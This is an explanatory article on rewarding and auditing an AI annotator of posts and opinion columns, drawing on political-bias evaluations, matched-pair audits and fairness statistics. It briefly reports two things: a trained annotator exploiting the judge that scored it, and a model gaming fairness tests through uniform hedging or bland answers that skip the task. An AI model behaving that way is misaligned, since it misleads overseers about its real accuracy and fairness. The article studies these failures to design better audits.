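If a developer added these rewards together, a false note could outscore a true one by being more popular. Suppose a false note has a predicted intercept of 0.60, a true one has 0.35, and accuracy earns a bonus of 0.20. The false note would score 0.60 and the true one 0.55. It is safer to require accuracy before giving any reward, as Wu and colleagues' sequence of tests would.

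Predicted ratings could then rank the drafts that pass, since raters are good judges of tone and of what their own side will accept. Both notes on rent control are accurate, so both pass, and the bland one still ranks ahead of the informative one, by 0.45 to 0.35. To reverse the order, the developer would need to add a bonus of more than 0.10 for supplying a relevant fact that the column left out.

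## Auditing an annotator for accuracy and fairness

Somebody has to check how the annotator handles real posts and columns, whatever rewards the developer chooses. The training score is poor evidence, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge that awarded it. An audit should start with samples of the annotator's work, then check the notes' sources, count the needless notes, ask authors about the summaries, and compare how the annotator treats matched arguments from opposing sides.

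### Notes and silences

The auditor needs a random sample of texts that the annotator commented on and another of texts that it saw but did not comment on. A single random sample of all the texts would contain too few notes. X's Community Writer submitted notes on about 1.3% of the posts in its largest feed over four weeks in June, so a random sample of 1,000 of those posts would include only about 13 with its notes.

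Even a low error rate among the posts left alone can mean thousands of missing notes. Suppose specialists read 300 of these posts and decide that six, or 2%, needed a note. At that rate, the system would have missed about 13,500 notes across the roughly 674,000 posts it left alone, more than it submitted. Because this estimate is based on only six cases, the true share could be from about 0.9% to 4.3%, or 6,000 to 29,000 missing notes. The auditor should also record which step dropped each post, because a filter that misses falsehoods needs a different fix from one that detects them but predicts that raters will reject the note.

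### Sources, needless notes and summaries

For each sampled note, the auditor lists the separate claims and opens the page cited for each. A quarter of the rater-approved health notes that Wu and colleagues examined failed a check of this kind. The auditor also needs to find out who publishes the source. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard audited 168 election answers from seven chatbots. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A note could represent such a page faithfully and still mislead its readers. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has an interest in the finding.

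The auditor can count even an accurate note as needless if hardly any readers from either side draw the wrong conclusion from the text alone. Raters' "note not needed" tags are easier to collect, but some raters presumably use them to protect their own side.

Next, the auditor asks authors whether the annotator's summary matches their argument, or whether they made the claim that a note attributes to them, and has somebody else judge any objections. The auditor should report the results for left-wing and right-wing authors separately, because an annotator could summarise one side well and caricature the other.

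### Anthropic's paired requests

A matched-argument test gives a system two inputs that differ in political side but are otherwise as similar as possible, then compares the outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes such a test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It has 1,350 pairs of requests across 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and evaluations of evidence. In one pair, one request is about Democratic healthcare policies and the other is about Republican healthcare policies.

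Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses. It scored even-handedness by whether both sides got similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, so a response with three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. It also checked whether each response acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

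Newer Claude models do better still. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests to write funny political stories or to persuade the user, which have little to do with commenting on a column.

Anthropic wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test, but its even-handedness evaluation uses model graders instead of checking with people on each side that they recognise their views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But models can agree because they share a bias. According to Harrison (2025), Republicans and Democrats in a Stanford study both perceived a left-leaning slant in popular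 models.

The graders also made different mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, in a subsample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An auditor who uses a model to grade notes should expect it to be similarly lenient towards bland ones.

### OpenAI's five versions of each question

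OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. One charged liberal question on immigration includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and its conservative counterpart includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". A GPT-5 model scores each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason.

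The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and charged liberal wording had a larger effect than charged conservative wording. This is a reason to test an annotator on angry columns as well as calm ones.

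OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most of those responses aren't about politics. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political ones could be biased. An annotator of opinion columns would be working almost entirely on political text.

### How strict the grader is

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, looked for subtler differences. They gave models the same request about matched subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and the right to bear arms. A judging model compared the two responses using a list of 38 slanting techniques, including selective evidence and unrepresentative examples. The result is a score called Sentiment Consistency. They also ran Anthropic's test on several of the same models:

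| Model | Even-handedness (Anthropic's test) | Sentiment Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

Both tests rank these four models in the same order of balance, but one test is much stricter than the other, and neither percentage is a natural pass mark. A host can learn more by comparing two annotators, or two versions of one, on the same test.

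Grok 4.3's 53% is also far below the 96% that Grok 4 scored in Anthropic's test. The newer model may be less balanced, or the set-up may have differed. Anthropic ran Grok 4 with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. An audit should therefore test the exact configuration that readers encounter.

Phan and colleagues score helpfulness separately because a model can look consistent by being equally cautious about everything. When they gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount. An annotator could similarly pass a fairness test by writing "others disagree" under every column.

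### Testing comments on someone else's text

Both companies' tests measure how a model treats a user who has asked for something. The author of a column hasn't asked for anything, and may be better off if the annotator stays silent. Most of the measures therefore need changing:

| Measure for answers to a user | Measure for comments on an author's text |
|---|---|
| Does the model refuse one side more often? | Does it comment on one side more often, when the texts need a note and when they don't? |
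| Does it dismiss the user's view? | Does it dismiss the author, or guess at their motives? |
| Does it amplify the user's slant? | Does it repeat the author's slant as fact, or answer with the opposite slant? |
| Does it mention opposing views? | Do the opposing views contradict something the author wrote? |
| Is the help equally thorough? | Are the evidence and the tone equally demanding? |

The pairs have to match in their facts as well as their form. A model can write equally good essays for and against a policy, but it shouldn't treat a true claim and a false one alike. The easiest way to match the facts is to invent both columns and the records the annotator can search. The rent-control column and its mirror image, in which a defender of the cap cites only the neighbouring city, would make a good pair because the same two records supply what each leaves out.

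The auditor should keep the author's name and the newspaper the same within each pair, since models can judge a text differently when it carries another author's name. The audit must also include the annotator's own searches, which OpenAI left out of its evaluation. Otherwise it would miss an annotator that finds good sources for one side and poor ones for the other.

Fresh pairs are necessary because developers can train on published ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs from the categories in Anthropic's public test and used them to make a model more even-handed. That may well improve the model, but it makes the public test weaker evidence of fairness. The auditor should also report which side the annotator treated worse. *Clash of Languages* (2026) does this by subtracting the refusal and hedging scores for one side of an issue from those for the other.

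An auditor can sometimes find matched test cases among real posts instead of inventing them. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* describes supporters of Donald Trump who reposted, word for word, a tweet of his that Twitter had labelled. Twitter put warnings on several copies but not on others, although most appeared within the same ten minutes. All the copies favoured one side, so the difference shows inconsistency rather than political bias, but it was still unfair to the people whose copies were labelled.

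### An audit with 200 matched pairs

Suppose an auditor writes 200 pairs of short columns, one left-wing and one right-wing in each. In 100 pairs, both columns contain the same kind of misleading omission and need a note. In the other 100, neither does. All the numbers here are invented:

| Pairs | Left-wing columns annotated | Right-wing columns annotated | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
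| 100 that need a note | 80% | 84% | 4 points | ±10 |
| 100 that don't | 18% | 34% | 16 points | ±11 |
| All 200 | 49% | 59% | 10 points | ±7 |

The margin depends on the pairs that the annotator treated differently. Out of the 200, it annotated only the left-wing column in 18 pairs and only the right-wing one in 38. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between sets of pairs like these, is:

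> √(18 + 38 − (38 − 18)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.037

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.2 points, so the true difference is probably between about 3 and 17 points. If the auditor treated the paired columns as unrelated groups, the margin would be 9.7 points.

The auditor can conclude that this annotator comments more often on right-wing columns than on comparable left-wing ones, and that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gap comes from needless notes. On columns that do need a note, the result is consistent with no bias but also with a gap of more than 10 points, so the auditor can't rule out bias there.

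These results don't show why the annotator behaves this way, or how large the gap would be on real columns rather than invented ones. They also apply only to this version of the annotator. To reduce the overall margin to 3 points, the auditor would need about 1,200 pairs, nearly as many as in Anthropic's test. Running each column several times would also help, because a model may comment on a text in one run and not in the next.

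### When one side gets more corrections

On real posts, the two sides' texts aren't matched, so unequal results are much harder to interpret. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) provides the best evidence from X. It covers 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024, before AI writers arrived. Of the notes contributors proposed, 60% were on Republicans' posts. Raters gave helpful status to 10.41% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. As a result, Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts with a helpful note as Democrats.

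Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans shared more misleading posts than Democrats. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random English-language sample, so posting volume doesn't explain the partisan imbalance in notes. If the imbalance arose because more contributors were Democrats who targeted their opponents, the bridging algorithm should have reduced it, but it was larger among helpful notes than among proposed ones.

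That is probably right about the direction, but the exact ratio is less certain. Helpful status reflects what raters accept, and they can deadlock over accurate corrections, as they did over Spencer Pratt's votes. The higher success rate of notes on Republicans' posts also doesn't show that contributors held Democrats to a stricter standard. If one side posts more blatant falsehoods, notes on its posts will succeed more often on average even when contributors demand the same evidence from everyone. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) discusses this problem, called infra-marginality, in which averages hide how a system treats borderline cases.

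An annotator could be equally accurate for both sides and still correct one side far more often. Imagine 1,000 posts by supporters of the rent cap, of which 100 are false, and 1,000 by opponents, of which 200 are false. The annotator catches 80% of the false posts and wrongly annotates 2% of the accurate ones, whoever wrote them:

| | Supporters' posts | Opponents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct notes | 80 | 160 |
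| Wrong notes | 18 | 16 |
| All notes | 98 | 176 |
| Share of notes that are wrong | 18% | 9% |

Opponents would see that they get nearly twice as many notes and suspect bias. To equalise the numbers, the host could remove 78 notes from opponents' posts, but even if those included all 16 wrong ones, 62 false posts would lose their correction. Adding 78 notes to supporters' posts instead would put at least 58 on accurate posts, because only 20 of their false posts still lack a note. Equalising annotation rates would make the annotator less accurate and treat accurate supporters worse.

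Supporters can also complain, because a note on one of their posts is twice as likely to be wrong. No adjustment removes every disparity of this kind. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for systems that score people's risk. Unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, a given score can't indicate the same risk in both groups while people with the same outcome also get the same average score in both groups.

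The best standard of fairness is to demand equally strong evidence from both sides. An auditor can test this by checking notes that the annotator almost didn't write. If specialists find that 70% of these borderline notes are right on supporters' posts but only 50% on opponents' posts, the annotator is accepting weaker evidence against opponents, even if its overall accuracy looks equal. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) formalizes this standard by requiring cases exactly at the threshold to have the same expected outcome in each group.

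The specialists' own politics could bias their judgments. Hiding the author's name and choosing specialists from both sides would help, but many posts reveal the author's politics in the first line. Matched pairs avoid much of this problem because the auditor decides in advance what is true.

An audit needs evidence from both matched pairs and real posts. If an annotator treats matched pairs alike but corrects one side more often on real posts, a likely explanation is that that side's posts contain more errors. Another is how posts reach the annotator, since users may request notes on one side's posts more often. If the annotator treats matched pairs differently, it is biased, although some of the gap on real posts may still reflect a real difference in errors.

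### What outsiders can inspect

X publishes far more material for such an audit than the Los Angeles Times does:

| Record | AI notes on X | Insights |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | Proposed notes, including those the public never saw | Whatever is on the page at the time |
| Readers' reactions | Individual ratings and reasons | No published data |
| How the system works | Scoring code, and the code of X's own writer | A general description and the suppliers' names |
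| Texts left alone | Separate access to posts needed | Columns without an analysis, in the newspaper's archive |

Renault and colleagues could do their study without X's cooperation because the notes and ratings were public. But they needed X's Pro API to draw the random sample of posts, and X's terms let them share only the posts' ID numbers, so anyone repeating the work has to fetch the text again. Because X has disclosed little about CN Grok's training, an outsider who reads the Community Writer's code may still be unable to explain why the model skipped a particular post.

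Universities are well placed to run these audits. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 Swedish political issues and compared about 148,000 texts with the parties' positions. The results favoured no single party, but Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The study was possible because anyone can send a request to these models, whereas nobody outside the Los Angeles Times can submit a test column to Insights.

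A publisher could help an auditor most by offering a private way to run test columns through the same annotator that readers see. The auditor would also need a log of each text as it stood when the annotator read it, the version of the model and its instructions, the sources it found, any score used to decide whether to comment, and every complaint. The log should include texts the annotator skipped.

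Hosts can do much of the auditing themselves, but outsiders should choose the samples and write the matched pairs. Companies that sell ratings, such as AllSides and NewsGuard, have the experience but might gain customers from a bad result, so they should publish their judgement of each text. A newspaper that annotates five columns a day produces about 150 analyses a month, few enough for a small team to check every one. The log must also keep deleted analyses. When the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from Gustavo Arellano's column, outsiders had to rely on screenshots.
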